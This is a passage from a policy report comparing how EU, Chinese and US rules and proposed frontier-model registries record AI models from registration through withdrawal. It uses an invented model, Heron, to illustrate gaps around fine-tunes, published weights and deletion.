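The crop code also refers to something that a laboratory can detect. A company that wants to sell a modified crop as food in the EU must supply a method for detecting its event, so inspectors can compare a shipment with its documents. If a bag of flour contains both MON810 and NK603, the laboratory can't easily tell whether the miller used the cross or mixed the two single lines, but it can detect both even if somebody has lost or falsified the papers.

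Farmers don't report when seeds die, so a genetically modified crop's record can end only when an authority withdraws the crop's authorisation or lets it lapse. The plants may keep growing after that. In 2007 the European Commission withdrew authorisation for several kinds of genetically modified oilseed rape that Bayer had already stopped selling. It allowed five years for the remaining traces to disappear from harvests. They didn't disappear in time, and the Commission extended the period twice, to the end of 2019.

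This is the closest of the five cases to a model with published weights. The company had stopped supplying the seed and didn't want to sell any more, but traces still turned up years later. Rape seeds can lie dormant in the soil, and harvesting machines carry them from field to field. Copies of weights are likely to last longer, because people keep them on purpose.

### Which of these conditions weights lack

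Much of what keeps the other records honest depends on the thing being scarce. Weights aren't, and no registration law can change that. A government can supply some of the other conditions, mainly for models that stay on a developer's servers:

| What helps to keep the record true | Weights on a developer's servers | Weights published for download |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the owner receives the item and reports its end | Absent, though a law could require an outside witness | Absent |
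| Someone loses money or a permit if the report is missing | Possible, because the developer is known and has a business to lose | Possible for hosting sites and large companies, but not for unknown holders |
| A transfer leaves the previous holder without the item | Absent | Absent |
| The item decays, dies or costs much to keep | Absent | Absent |
| An inspector can recognise the item without its papers | Possible with access to the weights | Possible for copies that an inspector can find |

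The outside witness is probably the most useful addition for a model on a developer's servers. Scrapyards and waste companies certify the disposal of other people's cars and cobalt, but the company that deletes a model's weights would normally also write the report, and it may have commercial reasons to keep a copy. A witness could watch the deletion and inspect the company's storage, but would still have to take the company's word that no copy existed elsewhere.

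Published weights have no final holder who could make such a report, and the registry wouldn't know the names of most people who had downloaded them. Officials could still record that the developer had stopped supplying the model, much as the Commission withdrew Bayer's oilseed rape while harvests still contained traces of it.

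## What AI registration laws record, from first entry to withdrawal

Several governments already require companies to register some aspect of their AI work, but rarely the models themselves. The EU has a database of finished products that use AI in sensitive areas and a separate list of the largest models. China registers services offered to the public and the apps that call them, while New York registers companies. What a government registers matters most at the end of a model's life, because an official can correctly close the record of a product or service while the weights behind it are still in use.

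### The EU's database of high-risk systems

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. Suppose a firm in Milan sells a tool that sorts job applications and runs on an invented model, Heron. Under Article 49, the firm must register itself and the tool in an EU database before putting the tool on the market. A Toronto firm selling the same tool in Italy would have the same duty, because the Act covers providers wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

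Under Annex VIII, the firm enters its contact details, the tool's trade name and any other reference that identifies it, the tool's purpose, a short account of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is on sale. The firm also uploads the instructions for use and a signed declaration that the tool meets the law.

The database has no field for the underlying model. The firm's technical documentation must describe any pre-trained model it took from another company, but the firm keeps those papers and shows them to authorities on request. If a tester found a dangerous fault in Heron, an official couldn't search the database for every hiring tool and exam marker that runs on it, unless the firms had mentioned Heron in their descriptions.

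The entry has a status field, which applies to the tool but not to Heron. It shows whether the tool is on the market or in service, no longer on the market or in service, or recalled. The provider must keep the entry up to date, but the annex sets no deadline for recording a change. The Act also sets no date for removing old entries, so the Milan firm's entry could outlast its tool, unlike a battery passport, which can't outlast its battery.

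Article 71 makes most of the database public. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go into national registers.

Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system and link to the provider's entry. If they find that the provider has no entry, Article 26 forbids them to use the system. This works like the slaughterhouse's check on cattle passports. Private employers have no such duty, so a hiring tool sold only to companies would not be checked this way. Its provider would still risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to register.

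### What the 2026 amendments changed

A provider that concludes its hiring tool isn't high-risk, for instance because the tool performs only a narrow preparatory task, must still register under Article 49(2). In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop that duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In a joint letter described in EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, 60 civil society groups, public authorities and individuals objected that companies could then stay out of the database simply by claiming their systems weren't high-risk.

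The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. It must still name the legal condition it relies on and keep the status field current, and national authorities can ask for its full assessment. Outsiders will be able to see who has claimed the exception but will have little information for judging the claim.

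Lawmakers also postponed the provisions that define high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The duty to register is not on the list of postponed provisions, but nobody has a high-risk system to register until the definition applies, so the database will stay largely empty until at least the end of 2027.

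Some systems may never appear in the register. The Act exempts systems that were already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a system qualifies if even one unit was on the market by then. If the Milan firm sells its tool to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool for years without registering it. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. By contrast, the US rules on radioactive sources required licensees to register their existing stock first.

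The Omnibus improved one rule that resembles the battery law's treatment of repurposing. If a company turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider of the result, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that specific system. The original provider must hand over its technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. The amended law adds fines for refusing, but it does not link the two companies' records. The original provider can also avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

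### Withdrawal, recall and the papers left behind

If the Milan firm has reason to think its tool breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. It must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the customers who use the tool. If the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must also inform the market surveillance authority, which can order the same measures.

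Disabling is the most useful of these for software. A firm that runs the tool on its own servers can switch it off for every customer in minutes. It can't do that to a copy that a customer has installed, let alone to weights that strangers have downloaded. The Omnibus makes some allowance for this in its new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. According to the preamble, a provider that learns people are getting around its safeguards should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

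Some of these orders will come from the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The amended Act puts it in charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group. A chatbot from Heron's own company would fall under the AI Office, while the Milan firm's hiring tool would stay with the Italian authorities. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, with the names of the parties and any penalties. An outsider could therefore learn why it ordered a withdrawal, which the database's status field wouldn't show.

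Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management records, decisions of any outside assessor and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must also decide how these documents will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt. The list does not include model weights, and the Omnibus did not amend it.

The ten-year period for keeping the papers runs from the start of sales. If the Milan firm launches its tool in January 2028 and withdraws it in December 2037, it can throw the papers away a month later. An investigator who got them in time could read how the tool worked, but she couldn't run it to check unless someone had kept the weights.

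### The EU's list of the largest models

The EU registers models themselves only if they are among the most powerful. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies book their computing long in advance, so Heron's developer might have to notify the Commission during training, before Heron's final weights existed.

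The notification must include whatever the Commission needs to confirm that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to name a parent model, supply a hash of the weights or state who holds them. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models it wasn't notified about.

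The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for the first list and provides no status for a retired model. A developer whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Retirement would only partly support such a request, because the Act's criteria include the number of users, which would fall to zero when Heron's company stopped serving the model, but also the number of parameters and the training compute, which would stay the same.

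Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, and to fine developers that don't comply. But the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, not models. This probably makes little difference for a model on the developer's servers, but it isn't clear what would count as a recall of published weights.

Developers have to document much more about their models than they put in the notification. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, includes a documentation form with a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash. In another field, "model dependencies", the developer names any general-purpose model already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. This field is the closest thing in the EU's scheme to a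 record of a model's lineage.

The form isn't part of any register, though. The developer keeps it, along with earlier versions, for ten years after the model's release and gives it to the AI Office on request. Developers that haven't signed the code don't have to use the form. The Act also exempts models under free and open-source licences from this kind of documentation unless they carry systemic risk. That exemption probably covers most of the models on Hugging Face, including the openly licensed fine-tunes that are hardest to trace.

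The code's chapter on safety and security, which covers only models with systemic risk, requires companies that signed it to protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. A company can therefore avoid the cost of guarding an old model by deleting it, but this commitment doesn't require it to tell anyone it has done so.

### China's filing numbers

Convergence Analysis called China's registration rules the earliest and, as of 2024, the most comprehensive. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs several overlapping procedures for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include ordinary chatbots.

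The oldest procedure, in force since March 2022, covers algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lists the kinds of algorithms covered, including those that rank search results, recommend videos and generate text. Since January 2023, rules on synthetic media have required filings from both the company that offers a service and the company that supplies the technology behind it.

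A provider has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. It must report any change within ten working days. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, a provider that stops its service has 20 working days to cancel the filing and make proper arrangements. The authorities cancel the filing themselves if the provider doesn't, or if they have closed its website or revoked its business licence. The 2023 rules on generative AI extend these duties to chatbots and image generators.

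This is a better exit rule than the EU's, because it has a deadline and a fallback for companies that ignore it. But it covers only the service, so Heron's company could cancel its filing and still keep the weights, go on using them in-house and offer them again later under a new filing.

Companies must complete a separate procedure before they offer generative AI to the public. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, another guide for companies, describes two routes. A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers, normally has to file with the national CAC. A company that only calls an already filed model through an interface registers its app with the local office. Fine-tuning a filed model can move a company from registration to filing, but no published rule sets how much fine-tuning it takes. Tools offered only to a company's own staff generally need neither.

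A filing usually describes the model's origin and training data, what the service can do, and how the company controls its content and risks. A registration requires less information, mainly who runs the app and which filed model it calls.

An app that is already running must display the name of the model it uses and that model's filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of filed services. This gives Chinese officials a link between apps and models that the EU's database lacks. If the CAC found a fault in Heron, the local offices should be able to identify the registered apps that call it, and a user could check an app's product page to see whether it uses Heron.

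Filing numbers also appear in the records of physical products. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that several iPhones sold in mainland China received new network-access certificates on 29 September 2026, and that the entries now include filing numbers for three AI services. One is for Apple Intelligence and two are for services from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. Each number consists of a place, a name and a string of digits, as in ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901.

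Those last digits look like a date, 1 September 2023. Alibaba has released several generations of its Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen) models since then, and the phones are unlikely to rely on the 2023 weights. The number therefore seems to identify the service rather than a particular set of weights. An investigator who wanted to know which weights had produced a harmful answer in March 2025 would also need the company's logs.

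### What China's totals count

The CAC publishes running totals every couple of months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Mondaq gives those for April. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August. The latest figures are in the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026.

| Total by | Services filed nationally | Apps and features registered locally |
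|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations more than doubled in ten months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the figures don't show how many models Chinese companies have developed or how many companies are active, since one company can file several services.

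The CAC's totals don't show how many services are still running either. In September and October it added 133 filings to the previous 1,112 and reported a total of 1,245, the exact sum. The total for registrations also rose by exactly the number of new ones, 224. Either no service closed in those two months or the CAC doesn't subtract the ones that did. With more than 1,800 entries in a fast-moving market, the second explanation seems more likely. The notice reports that one company changed its filing, but it has no line for cancellations.

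The records should at least become easier to search. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithms, synthetic media and blockchain services, and shut down the separate systems for algorithms and blockchain. CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) says companies will file through the new system and the public can look up filings there.

In April 2026, Chinese officials began a national campaign that had failure to file or register as one of its main targets. In the first phase, they took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Mondaq. The campaign also covered many other offences, and the figure isn't broken down, so it doesn't show how many of these products were missing from the register. Mondaq also describes a company that added a filed model to its own product and assumed that the model's filing covered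 the product. Local inspectors disagreed and made the company correct this.

The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a developer that only publishes weights may have nothing to file. Whoever builds a public chatbot on those weights would have to file instead.

### The United States, from a federal order to state laws

For a little over a year, the United States had a federal reporting duty that came closer to tracking model weights than any current law does. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to companies that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Convergence Analysis, these companies had to regularly report their training plans, their safety test results, who owned and who possessed the weights, and how they protected the weights from theft.

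A company that had given Heron's weights to a partner would have had to report that the partner had them. The order set the threshold above the compute of any existing model, so it was meant for the next generation of models. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication instead of registration. A developer must post a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. California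 keeps no central index of these reports, and the law doesn't require developers to name a parent model or to update the page when they retire a model.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why, as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. This retention requirement is the law's nearest equivalent to the EU's ten-year rule, and both cover only documents.

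California requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and the theft leads to death or injury, the developer has 15 days to report it. This requirement doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone, though a registry that tracked copies would need to record it right away.

New York copied most of this and added a register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the register. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general can also enforce some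 of the Act's duties.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the register's rules. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. "Large" again means more than $500 million in yearly revenue. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, gives the threshold for a frontier model as more than 10^26 operations.

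The statement must contain:

- the developer's name and every name it does business under
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its larger owners, which for a private company means anyone with 5% or more, including some former owners
- three contact people

No item on the list concerns a model, so a company with one frontier model and a company with twelve could file very similar statements. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but New Yorkers won't be able to see which models those developers run.

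This could change without a new law. Section 1428 also requires the statement to contain any other information the office asks for, and the office can make rules. The office could ask each developer to list its frontier models, the models they came from and whether they are still in use, which would give it the beginnings of a lifecycle registry, at least for the richest companies.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or the frontier model has a new owner. The ownership rule resembles the one for transferring a car, but it doesn't cover most of what happens to weights. If Heron's company sold Heron, it would have to file again. If it gave a partner a copy, published the weights or deleted them, it would still own the model, and its statement would still be accurate unless the office had asked for such details. A buyer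 with revenue below $500 million wouldn't have to file, so an ordinary sale could remove a frontier model from the scheme.

Section 1428 has no procedure for leaving the register. A company that stops running frontier models can presumably let its statement lapse, and the office would then have to find out whether the company had stopped or had forgotten to renew.

The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The penalty probably won't frighten anyone, but the statement is short and the companies are well known, so they have little reason to refuse. They might have more reason to refuse if the law required the full history of every model.

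The section takes effect on 1 January 2027. More states may follow. Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

### How each scheme treats the end of a model

The provisions in the table don't require a developer to keep or destroy a model's weights when it retires the model, although courts and regulators can sometimes order deletion under other laws. The record-keeping rules apply to documents. A developer that retired Heron could delete every copy or keep one for thirty years, and would comply with the provisions either way.

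| Scheme | Unit registered | Parent model recorded | Status at exit | Duty to keep or delete weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database (Article 49) | High-risk AI system | No field for it | No longer on the market or in service, or recalled | None; documents for ten years |
| EU list (Article 52) | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Not required in the notification; the Code of Practice form has a field, but the developer keeps the form | None for retirement | None; documents for ten years under the code |
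| China, algorithm filing | A provider's algorithm | No field for it in Article 24 | Cancelled, by the provider or the authorities | None in the filing rules |
| China, generative AI filing | Service offered to the public | Filing usually describes the model's source | Cancelled, under the algorithm rules | None in the filing rules |
| China, local registration | App or feature that calls a filed model | Yes, the filed model it calls | None given in the CAC's notices | None given in the CAC's notices |
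| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Company's reports on models above 10^26 FLOP | Not on the list of required reports | None | None; companies reported who held the weights |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing; developers publish a report on each model | No field for it | None | None; redacted text for five years |
| New York, Section 1428 | Large frontier developer | No, unless the office asks for it | None; the statement needs renewal after two years | None in this section |

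## Proposals for a registry of frontier models and how it would be enforced

Existing laws mostly register products, services or companies. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has argued for a national registry of frontier models themselves. They propose to enforce it mainly by requiring customers to check that a model has a valid entry before using it.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) published the original proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. They wanted developers to register any model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, and governments to make it illegal to use an unregistered one.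 An existing department such as Commerce or Energy could run the registry, perhaps at first under laws already in force.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned the essay into a detailed design in September 2024. In her 2026 article, Hadfield suggested that customers might need to check a model's registry entry every time they use the model. She also explained that the registration threshold is meant to mark the point where the government stops knowing what companies are building, rather than the point where models become dangerous.

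### Which models would have to register

Under the example thresholds in the 2024 design, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- Its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the small pieces (often parts of words) into which developers divide data.
- It uses at least 10^12 of its weights at a time while running.
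- Its training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or has proved able to make dangerous work on one easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers so that no model released before January 2024 would qualify. Developers would not have to write up old models, but later fine-tunes of those models would have no registered parent.

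Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. Earlier registration would give officials more warning, but companies train many experimental models that they never release, and they can't report test results before running the tests. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals its weights. Under their rule, the company behind the invented model Heron could use it in-house for a year without registering it.

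### What an entry would contain

An entry would begin with the developer's legal name and contact details, the model family's name, a unique name for each version, and the release date. The developer would report the number of weights and the training compute, each accurate to within 10%, and the amount of training data, accurate to within 5%. It would also describe the model's general design and purposes, the tests it ran, how it protects the weights and how it monitors the model after release. Finally, it would state whether the public can download the weights, and under what licence.

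Each version also has a status. McKernon and colleagues give "on the market" and "recalled/no longer on the market" as examples. If officials used those categories as written, a model the developer recalled because it was dangerous would have the same status as one that had become obsolete.

Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would burden companies for little benefit, and yearly ones would leave entries out of date. The updates were partly meant to cover older models, since a developer might weaken a model's security or open new ways to use it years after release. But if the half-yearly update is the only deadline, Heron's company could stop serving Heron in January and leave it listed as "on the market" until the summer.

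The design has no field for a parent model, an archived copy or a deletion. McKernon and colleagues say security standards should cover disposal, but they don't require developers to report it.

Nearly all of the registry would stay confidential. Approved officials could read the entries, but everyone else could only check whether a particular developer had registered a particular model.

### One call to a hosted model

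The proposed enforcement is based on rules for employers and banks. An American employer can be penalized for failing to check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and a bank can be penalized for failing to check that a business opening an account has registered with the state. Similarly, a company could be fined for buying AI services without checking that the model was registered.

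The 2023 essay applied this duty to individuals as well as to companies and governments. McKernon and colleagues saw little point in prosecuting everyone who uses a chatbot and expected the rule to work mainly between businesses. For example, a phone maker that faced fines for building in an unregistered model would demand a guarantee from the model's developer. They also suggested delaying the duty by six to twelve months so that buyers could learn about it.

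Suppose an insurer in Chicago pays Heron's company to summarise claims:

1. Heron's company registers the model and receives an identifier for it.
2. An employee at the insurer asks for a summary, and the insurer's software sends Heron's identifier to the registry's public lookup.
3. The lookup confirms that the entry is valid, and the software sends the claim to Heron.
4. A tester later finds that Heron helps people break into computer networks, and officials suspend its entry.
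5. At the next request, the lookup returns "suspended" and the software stops. If the insurer overrides the check, it risks a fine.

Hadfield describes suspension as an "off-switch". Suspension could end Heron's lawful sales within minutes, and officials wouldn't need access to the company's servers. Heron would keep running on those servers, and the company's staff could still use it.

How quickly a suspension takes effect depends on how often buyers check the registry. Hadfield raises the possibility of a check at every call but leaves the technical design open. A daily check could leave a suspended model in use for up to a day, while a check at every call would make every customer's service depend on the registry staying online. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a digital certificate or logo that developers could display, like the padlock in a web browser. A certificate issued before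 a suspension would still look valid afterward unless the buyer's software checked whether officials had revoked it.

The lookup confirms only the status of an identifier, so the insurer has to trust that Heron is the model behind it. Hadfield describes this problem in testing, where people who reach a model through an interface find it hard to tell whether the developer has changed it or which model handled a given request. Heron's company could send the insurer's claims to an unregistered successor and still use Heron's identifier. An inspector with access to the company's servers might discover this, but the insurer probably wouldn't.

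### One company running downloaded weights

Suppose an engineering firm in Denver downloads Heron's published weights in January, while the entry is valid, and runs them on its own computers. Officials suspend the entry in February. The check depends on a buyer who can refuse to deal with a seller, but the firm is buying nothing, and its requests never leave the building. If the law still required a check, the firm would have to police itself, and officials would have little chance of noticing if it didn't.

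Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should cover this kind of internal use, saying it depends on the risks. She adds that open-weight models don't currently count as frontier models because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. Size is a weak reason to exclude them now that the best downloadable models are so close behind the best closed ones.

Hosting sites and cloud companies could do some of the checking, but the Denver firm already has its copy and runs it on its own computers.

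Hadfield also proposes a separate register for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as signing contracts, with little supervision. If the Denver firm used Heron to run a purchasing agent, its suppliers would have to check the agent's registration before dealing with it. The check would apply even if the firm ran the weights on its own computers. It wouldn't help if the firm used Heron to look for weaknesses in other people's networks, because the targets wouldn't know they were dealing with an agent.

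The lookup can also find no entry. Suppose the Denver firm downloads Egret, an anonymous developer's fine-tune of Heron, and it isn't in the registry. The duty to check covers only models above the thresholds, so the firm can't tell whether Egret is illegal to use or exempt. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to large clients that a model is either registered or exempt. That should work for ordinary business contracts, but an anonymous uploader offers no contract. And because entries don't name parent models, suspending Heron wouldn't affect Egret, even though Egret carries Heron's weights.

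### Registering models or regulating developers

Two years after the 2023 essay, the same think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, published a case for a different approach. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to large developers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

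Critics of model-based rules object mainly that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. The much smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects.

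According to figures that McKernon and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in September 2024 would take about an eighth of that in September 2026, and its developer wouldn't have to register it. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more and more models behind the frontier cross the threshold.

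McKernon and colleagues recommend that officials keep revising the thresholds and add tests of dangerous abilities once those tests are good enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that officials could keep up. They also point out that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Companies and regulators could also disagree about which computation to count. Suppose Heron's training used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another model used 10^25 FLOP to write some of Heron's training examples. The company must register Heron only if the second figure counts, which would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several problems like this and expect different American states to resolve them differently.

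Some risks also come from how a company behaves. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a rival government steal a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They contrast this with drugs, which usually don't become riskier because of something the maker does after shipping them.

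The comparison is convincing for a model on a developer's servers, which the company can change or misuse every day. Published weights, such as Heron's, are more like the drug. They stay the same whatever the company does next, so a rule about the company's conduct affects them much less.

The two approaches would leave very different records of lineage. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what counts as a new model when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adapt old ones. They propose that each company regularly report whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is "training, storing, or deploying". Under such a rule, they write, "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models". This avoids many disputes over those boundaries, but officials wouldn't necessarily receive a list of models or a record of which were derived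 from which. Suspension would also be less precise, since a buyer could check only the company's standing, and suspending the company would stop every model it sells.

The word "storing" is an advantage because it covers a retired model kept in an archive. However, if a company cut its spending below $1 billion, the scheme would no longer cover the company or its archive.

Neither approach deals well with Egret. A model registry could include it if lawmakers decided that an outsider's fine-tune needed an entry. Rules for large developers would not cover it, because its maker would never reach the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They think strict rules on using and possessing models might then be justified, but would seriously threaten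 personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

A lifecycle registry could use spending to decide which companies must file, and require those companies to register every model they hold and list its parent models. This would avoid most disputes over compute. Officials would still have to decide when a modified model needs its own entry, and the registry would omit models made by small outside developers.

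### A federal blueprint from 2026

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is a blueprint for a federal law that would cover developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint of their own, and that Congress is considering many other measures.

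The federal regulator would publish a catalogue of companies' safety plans, but not of their models. ARI would apply its safety rules to models that a company uses only in-house, whereas the 2024 registry design leaves models out until their public release. Companies would also report quarterly on how far they had automated their AI research. Officials might learn from these reports that Heron had done much of the work on its successor, although no entry would link the two models.

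In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing a model or to recall one from service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Hadfield's article doesn't explain who could suspend a registration or how a developer could appeal, though a suspension could disrupt thousands of businesses at once.

ARI mentions significant fine-tuning only as one reason government examiners may have more work in future. The blueprint doesn't require developers to record a model's parents, and it has no rules on retirement, archiving or deletion. The table shows how the three proposals would treat some events in Heron's life.

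| Event | Model registry (2024) | Rules for large developers (2025) | Federal blueprint (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's company releases its own fine-tune | A new version in Heron's family, at least by name | Reported if it brings major new abilities or risks | Company publishes its test results |
| An outsider fine-tunes the published weights | Unclear; no field for the parent | Not covered, unless the outsider is a large developer | Not covered, unless the outsider meets both thresholds |
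| The company retires Heron but keeps the weights | Status changes by the next half-yearly update | Regular reports still cover stored models | No separate report |
| The company deletes the weights | No separate status | No separate report | No separate report |

### Costs, secrets and thieves

The burden on small developers is probably the easiest objection to answer. In 2024 only a handful of companies could train a frontier model, and McKernon and colleagues would mostly require information those companies already had. They warn officials not to overburden start-ups if the thresholds later cover them. Small customers may have more trouble, because a firm with no technical staff would have to work out whether an unlisted model was exempt.

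Trade secrets are harder to protect. Developers wouldn't hand over their weights or training data, but they would describe a model's design in enough detail for an expert to tell it from similar models, though not enough to copy it. McKernon and colleagues also chose not to require the sources of training data at first, because these are commercially valuable and can expose a company to lawsuits. Without those sources, a registry can't record the parent of a distilled model, so its record of lineage would be incomplete.

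The registry would attract thieves. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records, and would leave the locations of data centres out of the registry for this reason. Someone who broke in might get Heron's test results and an account of how the company guards the model, though not its weights. A lifecycle registry would be riskier if it recorded where companies kept their archived weights. It could instead name the holder of each copy and leave the exact location in the company's own records.

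### False entries and developers abroad

Hadfield and colleagues propose removal from the registry as the minimum penalty for a deceptive entry, and the 2024 design adds fines based on the company's turnover. Both penalties depend on someone noticing the deception, and a buyer who looks up Heron learns only that an entry exists.

Officials could check some reported figures with arithmetic. The 2024 design requires developers to report the total speed of the computers they used. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^26 in 30 days. If Heron's company used the whole cluster for a month but reported only 10^24 FLOP, an official would have good reason to ask what the machines were doing. No similar calculation could show whether the company had secretly kept a copy of a retired model. ARI proposes going further than either registry proposal by having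 government examiners test models and inspect companies' safety practices.

The buyer's check works better against developers abroad. A foreign company that sold access to an unregistered model would lose its law-abiding American business customers, even if no American court could reach it. The check puts no such pressure on a foreign developer that gives its weights away, because it has no sales to lose. McKernon and colleagues also hope that countries will recognise each other's registrations, so that companies needn't file the same information repeatedly. To do so, countries would have to agree on when two entries refer to the same model.

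### From registration to licensing

Critics who expect a registry to lead to further regulation can cite its supporters' own statements. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also say it could support licences, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important step towards licensing where policymakers want it.

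The power to suspend models would make a registry function much like a licensing system. As Hadfield describes it, officials could suspend a model because they had discovered a serious risk, even if its developer had reported everything correctly. They would do so without the published standards that a licensing law would normally contain.

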